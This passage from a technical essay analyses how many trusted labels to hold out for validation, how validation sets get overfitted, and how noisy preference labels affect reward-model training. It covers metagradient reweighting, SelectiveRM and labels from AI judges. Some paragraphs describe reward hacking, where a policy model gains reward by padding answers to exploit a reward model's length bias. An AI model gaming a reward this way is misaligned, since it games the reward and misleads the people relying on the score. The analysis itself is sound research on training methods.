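| 80 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.35 | 2.35 |

If the candidates are 5 points apart, holding out about 80 labels is best, but anything from 50 to 100 comes within a tenth of a point of that. If they are 1 point apart, the best number to hold out is about 6, which saves less than 0.02 points. So it makes sense to hold out labels when a team suspects that some of its candidates are bad, for example because a learning rate may be far too high or a late checkpoint may have memorised the errors, but not to choose between settings that all work.

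The $1/n$ curve is an assumption, but the replication in *Stronger Than You Think* allows a rough check. Two points per setting can't confirm the curve's shape, but they show how much its steepness varies. On IMDb, models trained only on trusted labels rose from 63.0% accuracy with 10 labels to 86.8% with 100. Fitting $c/n$ to this rise gives $c \approx 2.6$, and the Yelp results give $c \approx 2.0$. With continued fine-tuning, $c$ is about 1.1 on IMDb and 0.3 on Yelp, because the model has already learned much of the task from the noisy labels. Part of the rise with continued fine-tuning comes from better early stopping in the first stage.

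With a 5-point gap, the best number to hold out is about 50 for $c=2.5$, 80 for $c=1$ and 110 for $c=0.3$. The more the model has learned from the noisy labels, the more trusted labels the team can spare for validation.

The example also assumes that the team has no idea which candidate is better. If its usual setting is the better of the two 90% of the time, the team can train on all 200 labels with that setting and lose only 1.0 points on average, less than with the best split. The two approaches break even when the usual setting is better about 86% of the time. But a team with many candidates is more likely to pick a bad one by chance, which is a reason to hold out more labels.

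### What the classical results assume

Statisticians worked on this problem in the 1990s, mostly for small networks trained from scratch. In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation* (1996), Kearns proved a bound that contains the same two costs. (He uses "cross validation" for a single split into two parts.) His learner has a series of model classes, each of which contains the one before it. It trains a model of each size on a share $1-\gamma$ of the $m$ examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other $\gamma m$. With high probability, the error of that model is at most

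$$\min_d\left\{\epsilon(d) + \rho\big(d,(1-\gamma)m\big)\right\} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log D}{\gamma m}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\epsilon(d)$ is the lowest error any model of that size can reach, and $\rho$ limits how far a model's training error can be from its true error. $D$ is the largest size worth trying, so it is also the number of candidates. Holding out more examples raises the first part of the bound and lowers the second.

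Kearns worked through a simple case in which each input is a point between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates across $s$ segments of equal width. Without the constants, the training term for a model of the right size is $\sqrt{s/((1-\gamma)m)}$ and the selection term is $\sqrt{\log m/(\gamma m)}$. Their sum is smallest when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = \left(\frac{\log m}{s}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the best share to hold out is 52% for 10 segments and about 23% for 500. Kearns warns against taking such numbers literally because he had to guess the constants. He relies more on the shape of the curve, which is wide and flat when the problem is simple for the amount of data and narrower when the problem is harder.

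His simulations support this. With 5,000 examples, 30% of them randomly mislabelled, and 10 segments, holding out anywhere from 10% to 50% was nearly optimal. With 100 segments, holding out half was clearly worse. Holding out about 10% did nearly as well as the best share at 10, 100 and 500 segments.

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues later split the extra error from holding out examples into two terms. The first shrinks as the held-out share $\gamma$ grows, and the second is large only if the learning curve changes abruptly between $(1-\gamma)m$ examples, the number left for training, and the full $m$. They also showed that methods which add a complexity penalty to the training error instead of holding out data must do badly on at least one of two types of problem that cross-validation handles well.

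In an unpublished 1996 report, Isabelle Guyon studied how the validation share scales. According to *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997), the best share under her bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. Quadrupling the VC dimension therefore halves the best share. Amari, Murata and colleagues add that Kearns's bound scales the same way, although his formula for the segments contains a cube root.

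Amari and colleagues themselves studied early stopping. They assumed that another network of the same form had generated the labels, with some randomness, and that there were many more examples than parameters. The conference version of their paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, gives the average excess loss for a network with $p$ parameters as

$$\frac{2p-1}{4(1-\gamma)m} + \frac{1}{4\gamma m}.$$

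For a model with a large number of parameters $p$, the best share to hold out is about $1/\sqrt{2p}$, or 7% for 100 parameters. The share is small because the training examples are used to estimate all $p$ parameters, while the held-out ones are used only to choose when to stop training.

Their theory also implies that a team with enough data shouldn't hold any out for early stopping. Even a team that knew the ideal stopping point would gain only as much as it would by removing half a parameter from the model. In simulations with 108 parameters, training to the end on all the data was best once there were more than about 30 examples per parameter. With fewer examples, early stopping helped a lot. When there are about as many examples as parameters, or fewer, Amari and colleagues advise against a simple split because it takes scarce data away from training. They recommend regularisation or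 multi-fold cross-validation instead.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on 200 trusted reviews is far outside the range of this theory. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, so the formula would hold out one label in 16,000, and 30 examples per parameter would mean 3.75 billion labels. Fine-tuning on a few reviews presumably uses far fewer parameters, but the formula gives no way to count them. The theory also assumes that training starts far from the solution. Amari and colleagues point out that a network that starts very close to the solution may do best with no training at all. A pre-trained model starts much closer than a random one, so the stopping point can matter more than the formula implies.

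Kearns's assumptions don't fit fine-tuning much better. He assumes that the candidate models differ in size and that the learner finds the one with the lowest training error at each size. A team that fine-tunes RoBERTa compares copies of one network trained with different settings. These copies all have the same number of parameters, which is the quantity his bound depends on, and most of them can fit 200 labels perfectly.

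Both theories also assume that the training and validation examples come from the same source, and Kearns assumes that any label errors are independent of the input. Neither assumption holds if the team trains on labels from keyword rules, which make systematic errors, and validates on trusted labels. More training data then won't necessarily bring the model closer to the right answers, and holding out a trusted label doesn't shrink the noisy training set. The theories come closest to applying when the team trains and validates on trusted labels alone. Even then, the exact percentages are of little use, but the flat minimum in Kearns's simulations resembles the one in the worked example, so a moderate mistake in the split is unlikely to do much harm.

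### Using a label more than once

A team can validate on a label and later train on it. After using the held-out labels to pick its settings, the team can refit, which means training a new model on all 200 labels with those settings. Continued fine-tuning reuses its trusted labels in a similar way.

Cross-validation goes further. With five folds, the team trains each candidate five times on 160 labels and scores it on the other 40, so that all 200 labels help with the choice. It then refits the winner on all 200. For the two candidates that are 5 points apart, the methods compare as follows:

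| Method | Training runs | Labels used to choose | Labels the final model trains on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split of 120 and 80 | 2 | 80 | 120 | 1.21 points |
| The same split, then refitting | 3 | 80 | 200 | 0.88 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation, then refitting | 11 | 200 | 200 | 0.56 points at best |
| Fixed settings, right half the time | 1 | 0 | 200 | 3.00 points |
| Fixed settings, right 90% of the time | 1 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 points |

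Refitting on all 200 labels takes only one extra run but leaves no labels to check the final model with. If that run goes wrong, as fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes does, the team won't notice. The settings that worked best with 120 labels may also be slightly wrong for 200. The team can't reuse a checkpoint from the earlier run, so it has to stop the new run after the same number of steps or passes through the data and hope that performance peaks at about the same point.

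The 200 cross-validation scores come from five models, none of which is the final one, and any two of those models share three-quarters of their training labels. The loss for cross-validation is optimistic because it is calculated as if the scores were independent tests of the final model. With 20 candidates instead of two, cross-validation takes 101 runs.

Cross-validation scores can also vary a lot from one small sample to the next. When they do, the search favours settings that happen to suit the sample. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that low variance in a selection method's scores is at least as important as being right on average, the criterion people often use.

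Perez and colleagues found that choosing a prompt by cross-validation on five labelled examples fell well short of the best prompt and often did worse than a random choice. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and about 27% of the time it lowered accuracy by around 13%. With the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Neither using more computation on each estimate nor penalising prompts with variable scores helped much.

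More labels didn't clearly help either, at least up to 40, perhaps because 40 is still too few to separate similar prompts reliably. By the formula for two candidates, if two prompts are 5 points apart and disagree on 10% of inputs, a team using 40 labels will pick the worse one about 16% of the time. A team choosing among a dozen prompts will often have several that are closer together than that.

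Their experiment with fine-tuning is more relevant to the film reviews. They took ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a language model on a few examples, and gave it 32 labels for each of eight language tasks. Cross-validation had to choose among 16 combinations of settings, made up of four stopping points and four values for the share of words hidden from the model during training. Perez and colleagues then trained on all 32 labels with the chosen combination. These are the average scores over the eight tasks:

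| Choice of settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst | 69.4 |
| Average over all 16 | 73.9 |
| Chosen by cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Best | 77.2 |

The results come from only four sets of training examples, and the cross-validation score varied by about 2 points between them, so choosing settings by cross-validation may not be worse than choosing at random. But it clearly didn't gain much of the 3.3-point difference between the average and the best settings. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing settings better than the average would take several thousand examples.

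This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that a few validation labels per class were usually enough for a weak-supervision method to beat the rules. The candidate models probably explain the difference. Training on noisy labels produces some models that have copied the rules' mistakes and others that haven't, so their accuracy can differ widely. The 16 ADAPET combinations had all trained on correct labels, and most were presumably decent. Perez and colleagues also had to draw their training and validation examples from the same 32 labels, whereas Zhu and colleagues had thousands of noisy examples to train on.

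The remaining option is to fix the settings in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained for 6,000 steps without validation. Such settings usually come from tuning on other datasets with plenty of labels. That is a problem for researchers who want to show how well a method works with few labels, and Perez and colleagues advise them not to borrow settings tuned on validation examples from the same benchmark. A team that just wants a good classifier can borrow settings freely, but they may not suit its data, and without held-out labels the team may not find out.

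### What happens when a team keeps using the same validation set

The number of labels to hold out also depends on how often the team will use them. Earlier calculations assumed that the team picks the best of a fixed list of candidates. In practice, people look at the scores, think of an improvement and try again, so each new candidate depends on the validation labels through the earlier scores. The bias can then grow much faster than it would with a fixed list.

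As an extreme example, suppose a team has 200 validation reviews, half of them positive, and 100 models that guess at random. The best model will score about 59% by luck. The team can get a higher score without training on the validation labels. Using only the 100 models' scores, it can reverse the predictions of every model that scored below 50% and let all 100 vote. After the reversals, each model is right on about 52.8% of the validation reviews on average, and the majority vote is right on about 71%, though its true accuracy is still 50%.

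A team can unintentionally overfit to the validation set by keeping every change that raises the validation score and dropping every change that lowers it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst use the same held-out set many times. The analyst has no direct access to the set and can only submit queries, such as the accuracy of a given model. For each query, the algorithm goes through these steps:

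1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst then learns almost nothing about the held-out labels.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise and deducts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

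The guarantee rests on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the answers. For Thresholdout with $n$ held-out examples and noise of scale $\sigma$, changing one example can change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the answers barely depend on any one label, so the analyst can't overfit a model to the held-out set.

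With a few hundred labels, this guarantee is very weak. For 200 held-out reviews, a budget of 10 and noise of 2 percentage points, $\varepsilon = 20/(0.02 \times 200) = 5$, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of almost 150. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would take noise of 100 percentage points, which would make the answers useless. With 20,000 held-out reviews, noise of 1 point would give the same $\varepsilon$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. The square of 200 is 40,000, but the actual limit also depends on constants, which matter a great deal at this size.

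Thresholdout also saves its budget only when the training and held-out answers are close. A model fine-tuned on 100 trusted reviews may classify all of them correctly but only 87% of the held-out ones. With a threshold of a few percentage points, almost every query would use up part of the budget. If the training labels come from keyword rules, the training answer measures agreement with those rules, so even a good model may show a large gap.

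A team with few trusted labels is better off using them to compare fewer candidate models. It can drop runs that clearly failed, shorten the list using noisy validation labels if the errors are mostly random, and save the trusted labels for comparing the last few. If the errors are systematic, the shortlist should include some early checkpoints, because noisy validation labels would favour models that reproduce those errors.

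The team still needs a test set to get an unbiased measure of the final model, and that set has to come out of the same 200 labels. With 50 test reviews and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 5 points. Nested cross-validation avoids setting labels aside permanently. The team holds out each fifth of the labels in turn, runs the whole selection procedure on the other four-fifths, and tests the result on the held-out part. With 20 candidates and five folds at both levels, this takes 505 training runs. It also measures the procedure's average accuracy with 160 labels, not the accuracy of the one model that the team will use.

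## Trusted preference labels in reward-model training

A developer with many noisy preference labels and a few trusted ones can train a reward model on both, or use the trusted labels to decide how much weight to give each noisy one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compared these two options with dividing the trusted labels between them, and dividing them worked best. How far this result applies elsewhere depends on the kind of errors in the noisy labels and on what can be concluded from the paper's measure of success, loss on held-out pairs.

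### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula for paired comparisons turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Let $y_w$ be the answer that the label marks as better and $y_l$ the other one. Then

$$d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log P$. This is the logistic loss used for the film reviews, with the difference in scores as the margin.

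Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. If the label prefers the first, then $d=0.8$, the model gives that outcome a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the label wrongly prefers the second, the loss is 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ is also larger for the wrong label, with a magnitude of 0.69 compared with 0.31, so noisy preference labels can cause the same late memorisation as the noisy reviews.

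The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. A model that scores all answers equally has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so a reward model with a loss near 0.69 is doing little better than chance.

### What is noisy in preference data

People often disagree about which answer is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers at Anthropic and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model on human preferences and then a second model on its scores.) If two labellers err independently on the same share $e$ of pairs, they agree on $(1-e)^2+e^2$ of them. By that formula, labellers who agree on 72.6% of pairs each err on about 16%, and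 those who agree on 63% each err on about a quarter. If one of the two is always right, 63% agreement means the other errs on 37%.

Some of this disagreement arises because the two answers are about equally good, not because of error. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and, for each pair, averaged the models' score differences between the chosen and rejected answers. The average was only 0.003 for a pair in which a user wanted an outdoor running routine and both answers asked what kind. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average preferred the rejected answer even though they had trained on the label. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing those labels made it useful.

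Cheap labels have other problems. Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for one, flagged 10,000 votes as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. AI judges produce labels quickly and consistently, but they can make the same mistake repeatedly.

Automatic estimates of label noise are hard to interpret because they can miss consistent errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be wrong, on five datasets. It flagged 48% of the labels in one human-labelled dataset, 39% in Anthropic's and 6% in UltraFeedback, which an AI labelled. Such programs compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on similar labels. If an AI judge always prefers the longer answer, a model can predict its labels well, and the program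 will flag few of them.

### How much error a reward model tolerates

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are reversed. However, in their results at 30%, the worst of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept only 78.9% of its peak accuracy, though 13 kept at least 90%. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the peak were 70%, the worst case would fall to 55%, which is three-quarters of the way back to guessing.

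The datasets already contained errors before Shen and colleagues reversed labels at random. If 20% of the labels were wrong at the start, reversing 30% would leave 38% wrong. Reward models evidently learn something useful from very noisy labels, as long as the added noise is random.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversed labels can shrink the ideal score difference between two answers without changing which one scores higher. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the ideal difference is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. With 30% of labels reversed, A wins only $0.7\times0.9 + 0.3\times0.1 = 66\%$ of comparisons, and the ideal difference falls to $\log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$. Shen and colleagues saw this in practice, as the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% while most of the rankings stayed the same. With fewer training pairs, however, the model may not estimate such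 a small difference accurately enough to get the sign right.

None of this applies to systematic errors. Suppose that in a quarter of the pairs, one answer is the other with padding added. Careful readers prefer the shorter version, but an AI judge picks the padded one 60% of the time. The judge gets all the other pairs right, so only 15% of its labels are wrong, half the rate that Shen and colleagues tested. But most of its labels on the padded pairs are wrong, and the score difference that best fits them is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in favour of padding. The second model can then gain 0.41 on any answer by padding it.

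Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, list response length, phrasing and style among the superficial cues that reward models overrate and that a second model can exploit. Pan and colleagues tested several training methods on labels with simulated errors, in a study of noise that varies with the example. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, ordinary training explained 9% of the variance in the correct test labels, and the best method explained 31%. This kind of noise can therefore do a lot of damage, but their main comparison has no run with the same number of purely random errors, so it doesn't measure how much worse systematic errors are.

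### Following a weight through a stretch of training

Driss and colleagues learn a weight for each cheap preference label, as the 2018 reweighting algorithm did for images. The 2018 algorithm accounts for a weight's effect over only one training step, while their method uses a derivative called a metagradient to calculate the effect over many steps.

Two steps are enough to show the difference. Take plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, and suppose that both steps use every noisy pair. The model moves from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. With $f_i$ for the loss on noisy pair $i$, $w_i$ for its weight and $G$ for the loss on the trusted pairs, the chain rule gives

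$$\frac{\partial G(\theta_2)}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta_2)\cdot\Big[\nabla f_i(\theta_1) + (I-\alpha H)\,\nabla f_i(\theta_0)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss at $\theta_1$. The first term in the brackets is the effect of the last step, which the one-step method also measures. The second is what remains of the earlier step's effect. If the other pairs would teach the model the same thing anyway, $I-\alpha H$ is small in that direction, and the early contribution of pair $i$ hardly matters. A one-step method misses this.

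A full training run has too many steps for this to be cheap, so the usual version divides the run into segments, each 5 to 10% of the whole, and goes through them as follows:

1. Give every noisy pair the same weight and start from the original language model.
2. Train on one segment of the data with the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the trusted pairs, and its derivative with respect to the weight of every pair in the segment.
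4. Raise the weights that would have lowered this loss and reduce those that would have raised it.
5. Continue with the next segment. At the end of the data, put the model back to its starting point but keep the weights, and begin another pass.

The model restarts on every pass, so only the weights accumulate and the model doesn't get extra training on the same pairs. Driss and colleagues typically used 5 to 15 passes, so the method takes many times as much computing as ordinary training. In a test with 30,000 Arena pairs, once the method had run at least four passes, neither the one-step version nor any of the methods for selecting a subset of the data reached a lower loss with the same amount of computing or less.

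Selecting a subset of pairs can produce a very poor reward model. Driss and colleagues used three methods to score each Arena pair by its estimated influence on the trusted loss, then kept the highest-scoring tenth. In the tenth selected by TracIn, one of the three methods, the label favoured the shorter answer in 81% of pairs, compared with 40% in the full pool. The reward model's loss on held-out pairs was 1.74, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. A loss that high is only possible if the model is confidently wrong about many pairs. When 90% of the pairs were kept, the loss was 0.64.

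### The pool and the trusted pairs

The noisy pool came from Arena. Driss and colleagues had 155,577 votes after removing ties and longer conversations, and most of their experiments used a sample of these. The reward models started from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open language model with half a billion parameters.

The main trusted set covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Some of its pairs come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and were labeled by paid annotators who had a relevant degree or had worked in software engineering. In the rest, one answer is preferred over the other for its mathematical correctness. There were 6,796 pairs for guiding the weights and another 6,796 for the final test.

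A second set, called Expert, has 3,000 pairs for guiding the weights and 547 for testing. The name refers to the prompts, which are specialised questions from Arena. Ordinary Arena visitors supplied the votes, so these labels aren't clearly more reliable than the rest of the pool.

With the full Arena pool, learned weights lowered the loss on the STEM test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that is equally confident about every pair would need an accuracy of at least 62% to reach the first loss and at least 75% to reach the second. The actual models' confidence varies, so these aren't their accuracies, but the comparison shows that the improvement is not trivial.

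### The allocation test

A developer could train on the 6,796 trusted STEM pairs instead of using them to learn weights, so showing that learned weights beat equal weights isn't enough to decide how to use the pairs. Driss and colleagues therefore gave each approach the same number of STEM pairs, alongside 33,000 pairs from Arena, and compared three allocations. The first puts all the STEM pairs into training and learns no weights. The second uses all of them to guide the weights. The third uses 250 to guide the weights and puts the rest into training.

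| Budget | STEM pairs available | Used for weights in the split | Used for training in the split | Share used for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 1,699 | 250 | 1,449 | 15% |
| Half | 3,398 | 250 | 3,148 | 7% |
| Three-quarters | 5,097 | 250 | 4,847 | 5% |
| Full | 6,796 | 250 | 6,546 | 4% |

The split had the lowest loss on the held-out STEM pairs at all four budgets. Driss and colleagues plot the losses but state only this ranking in the text, so the order is safer to rely on than the size of the differences.

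The ranking is good evidence that a few hundred pairs can steer the weights of tens of thousands of others, but weaker evidence about the best division, because the split gives up very little training data. At the full budget, the choice is between 6,796 training pairs without weights and 6,546 with them, and the last 250 probably add almost nothing. Even at the smallest budget, the split keeps 85% of the STEM pairs for training. A developer with only 300 careful judgements would have to give up most of them to set aside 250, and the experiment doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't show that 250 is the best number, since it included no other split.

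Zhu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with text classifiers, where plain fine-tuning on trusted labels usually made elaborate methods unnecessary. The tasks may explain much of the difference. A pre-trained model can learn to recognise a positive review from a few dozen examples, but a model with half a billion parameters probably can't learn which of two proofs is correct from 1,699 comparisons. It can then still learn a lot from the Arena votes, and choosing the right ones matters more.

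### What could explain the result

How well the split did depends on the baseline it is compared with, and Driss and colleagues describe their direct-training baseline in two ways. In their list of baselines, the model trains on the noisy pool first and then on the trusted pairs, which is continued fine-tuning. In the caption to the allocation test, they call it "ordinary training" on a base of Arena pairs, which suggests that they mixed the two sets. Mixing would be the weaker baseline, as it usually was for Zhu and colleagues. STEM pairs would make up only 5% of the mixed training set at the smallest budget and 17% at the largest.

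If the baseline was trained on a mixture of trusted and noisy pairs, the test shows that learned weights improve training on a mixture. A second stage of training on trusted pairs alone might do as well with much less computation. None of the three allocations combines the methods, but a developer could learn weights with 250 trusted pairs, train on the weighted pool, and then fine-tune on all the trusted pairs, including those 250.

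The STEM pairs differ from the Arena pool in subject as well as reliability. Arena visitors ask about many subjects, including recipes and poetry, so the algorithm could lower its loss on STEM pairs by giving more weight to votes about mathematics and code, even if every vote in the pool were right. A developer could get part of that benefit without trusted labels by filtering the prompts by subject.

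Another experiment by Driss and colleagues suggests that a conversation's subject matters a lot. They learned a rule with 4,609 parameters that computes each pair's weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two answers, and it did about as well as learning a separate weight for every pair. Unless the order of the answers reveals which one won, such a rule gives a pair the same weight whether the vote was right or wrong, so it can only give some kinds of conversation more weight than others. The kinds given more weight may have more reliable votes, or they may just be closer to the test questions.

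The results with bot votes are better evidence that the weights can respond to bad labels. Driss and colleagues added the 10,000 flagged votes to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones. Performance fell with ordinary training, especially when bots made up a large share of the votes, and learned weights restored it in almost all cases. The bot votes' weights drifted downwards during training. The target in these runs was Expert, which comes from Arena itself, so it differed less from the pool than STEM did.

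On Expert, with the full Arena pool, the weights overfitted the 3,000 target pairs. The first few updates to the weights lowered the loss on the test pairs, but later ones raised it while the loss on the target pairs kept falling. Driss and colleagues report notable overfitting in three runs, with pools of 70,000 to about 156,000 pairs, which fits the idea that a given meta set is easier to overfit when there are more adjustable weights. The allocation test used a much smaller pool of 33,000 Arena pairs plus the STEM pairs, but it also had only 250 target pairs, so it must have depended on stopping the updates before they overfitted.

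Each experiment used another 100 labeled pairs, the same ones for every method, to choose the checkpoint. These pairs are outside the budget, so the split actually used 350 pairs for purposes other than training. They may also have helped the weighting method more than the baseline, because its ten passes of ten segments produce about 100 checkpoints to choose from, while a single ordinary run divided in the same way produces ten. The STEM test pairs were not used to choose the checkpoint, so the reported losses measure the chosen models fairly. But without the extra 100 pairs, the developer might have kept a much worse model.

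Finally, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better rankings. A reward model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly, always with a score difference of 2, has an average loss of 0.83. Dividing all its scores by about 3.2 lowers the loss to 0.65 without changing any rankings. Some of the improvement in the experiments could come from better-calibrated confidence like this. Even a reward model with better rankings may have flaws that a second model trained on its rewards could exploit. Driss and colleagues didn't train a second model in the allocation test, so the result isn't direct evidence of how an assistant would behave.

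They did test one outcome closer to practical use. Arena ranks AI models by the votes their answers receive, and a reward model can also rank them by averaging the scores it gives to each model's answers. On AI models held out from training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.57 with weights tuned on preference pairs. It rose to 0.63 with weights tuned to reproduce the Arena ranking, but training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.33. Across nine other divisions of the AI models, the median correlations were 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with pair-tuned weights and 0.95 with ranking-tuned weights. For a goal like this, using the trusted information to set weights is better than training on it.

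Learning the weights on a small model and a subset of the votes can reduce the computation needed. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without further metagradients. The 4,609-parameter rule could also weight votes that were not used to learn it. After being learned from a base of 45,000 Arena votes, it improved training on all 155,577.

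### Why a few trusted pairs might select better than they correct

Driss and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer weighting to fine-tuning. They argue that a handful of trusted examples may be too few to remove a bias from a trained model but enough to identify which noisy data would have produced an unbiased one.

The proof is for linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The correct label depends only on the first feature. The second should not matter, and for a reward model it could be the length of the response. Half of the noisy labels are correct, and the rest are too high by $\delta$ when the second feature is positive and too low by $\delta$ when it is negative. There are also a great many weak features unrelated to the correct label, which let the model memorise individual examples.

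A model that trains on all the noisy data gives length a coefficient of

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\delta,$$

however much data there is. Fine-tuning on $n'$ trusted examples then reduces the coefficient, but doesn't remove it. The model has more parameters than trusted examples, so it can fit those examples perfectly by using the weak features and leave part of the bias in place. The share that remains is roughly

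$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+n'},$$

where $\lambda$ is the combined variance of the weak features and so measures how easily the model can memorise.

The alternative in the theorem is to use the trusted examples to choose a subset of the noisy data. This method trains a model on every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half the pool, and keeps the subset whose model has the lowest loss on the trusted examples. Since half the labels are right, at least one of these subsets almost certainly contains no wrong labels, and a model trained on it approaches the right answer as the pool grows. Four trusted examples are enough to find a subset about as good, because in the theorem's limit the models differ only in their coefficients on the first two features. With four trusted examples, the chosen model's expected error is at most 12 times that of the clean subset's model, so it goes to zero as the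 clean subset's error does. With 250, the bound falls to about four times.

The search is impossible in practice because choosing subsets of 40 from just 100 noisy examples would mean training more than $10^{28}$ models. The real algorithm adjusts continuous weights step by step, and Driss and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best subset. The overfitting on Expert also shows that real reward models can't be reduced to two numbers.

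The theorem also matters less as the trusted set grows. If $\lambda=1$, fine-tuning on four trusted examples leaves about 20% of the bias, but fine-tuning on 250 leaves only 0.4%. At 250 examples, the argument matters in practice only if the model can memorise very easily. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, 80% of the bias would remain. A large language model may well memorise that easily, but the experiments don't measure this. The proof also needs enough correctly labelled data to fill a subset. If an AI judge gave every long answer a small bonus, no clean subset would exist, and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

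A further theorem covers a pool in which every label is right but the trusted examples emphasise different features from the pool. Selecting a subset can still beat fine-tuning, because it makes the pool resemble the target. In this construction, the advantage disappears when the target and the pool have the same mix of features. The theory is therefore consistent with both explanations of the STEM result, better labels and a better match in subject, but doesn't show which is correct.

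### Labels from AI judges

Driss and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs of answers that Arena visitors had voted on. It agreed with the visitors 68% of the time. The visitors make mistakes too, so the model's error rate isn't necessarily 32%. If the visitors and the model each erred independently on 20% of pairs, they would also agree on 68%.

They then trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 AI labels for other pairs, and on both together, and tested the models on Expert. With equal weights, the human votes alone gave the lowest loss and the AI labels alone did poorly. With learned weights, the model trained on AI labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human votes, and the model trained on both did best.

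The poor result for unweighted AI labels could be due to random errors by the judge rather than systematic biases. If it had randomly reversed 32% of the visitors' votes, the earlier rule of thumb would make 110,000 of its labels worth about 14,000 of theirs, well below 45,000. The test also favours the human votes, because its labels came from Arena visitors too. It would penalise an AI judge for being right where most visitors were wrong. A test set labelled by people who had checked the answers would give a fairer comparison.

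Still, the experiment suggests that weighting can keep the useful machine-made labels when plain mixing does harm, as it did for most of Kurniawan and colleagues' tweet classifiers. But setting the weights requires trusted pairs, and the Expert target had 3,000 of them.

### Other methods for noisy preferences

Several recent methods ask for fewer trusted labels, or none. They differ mainly in what they assume about the errors.

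Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, drops labels that contradict the model's predictions on similar texts. It represents each prompt and answer as a list of numbers and matches the labelled examples with the model's predictions. A match gets a higher penalty if the texts are dissimilar or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the examples with the highest penalties and trains on the rest. It repeats this at every update, so a dropped label can return if the model's predictions change.

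This method raised the explained variance on HelpSteer from 9% to 31%. Label Wave, a simple stopping rule that needs no validation data, reached 24% in the same comparison. Unlike Driss and colleagues, Pan and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model, scores on three safety tests judged by an AI rose from 0.73 to 0.75, from 0.22 to 0.27 and from 0.66 to 0.68.

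SelectiveRM doesn't need a trusted set, but it works best when the share of data it keeps is close to the share of correct labels. A developer could estimate the share of correct labels by carefully judging a small random sample. With 200 judgements, the estimate of a 20% error rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the developer could still use the judgements for training. But Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. If an AI judge prefers padded answers throughout the data, its wrong labels agree with one another, so the method would keep them and might drop the few correct labels on similar answers.

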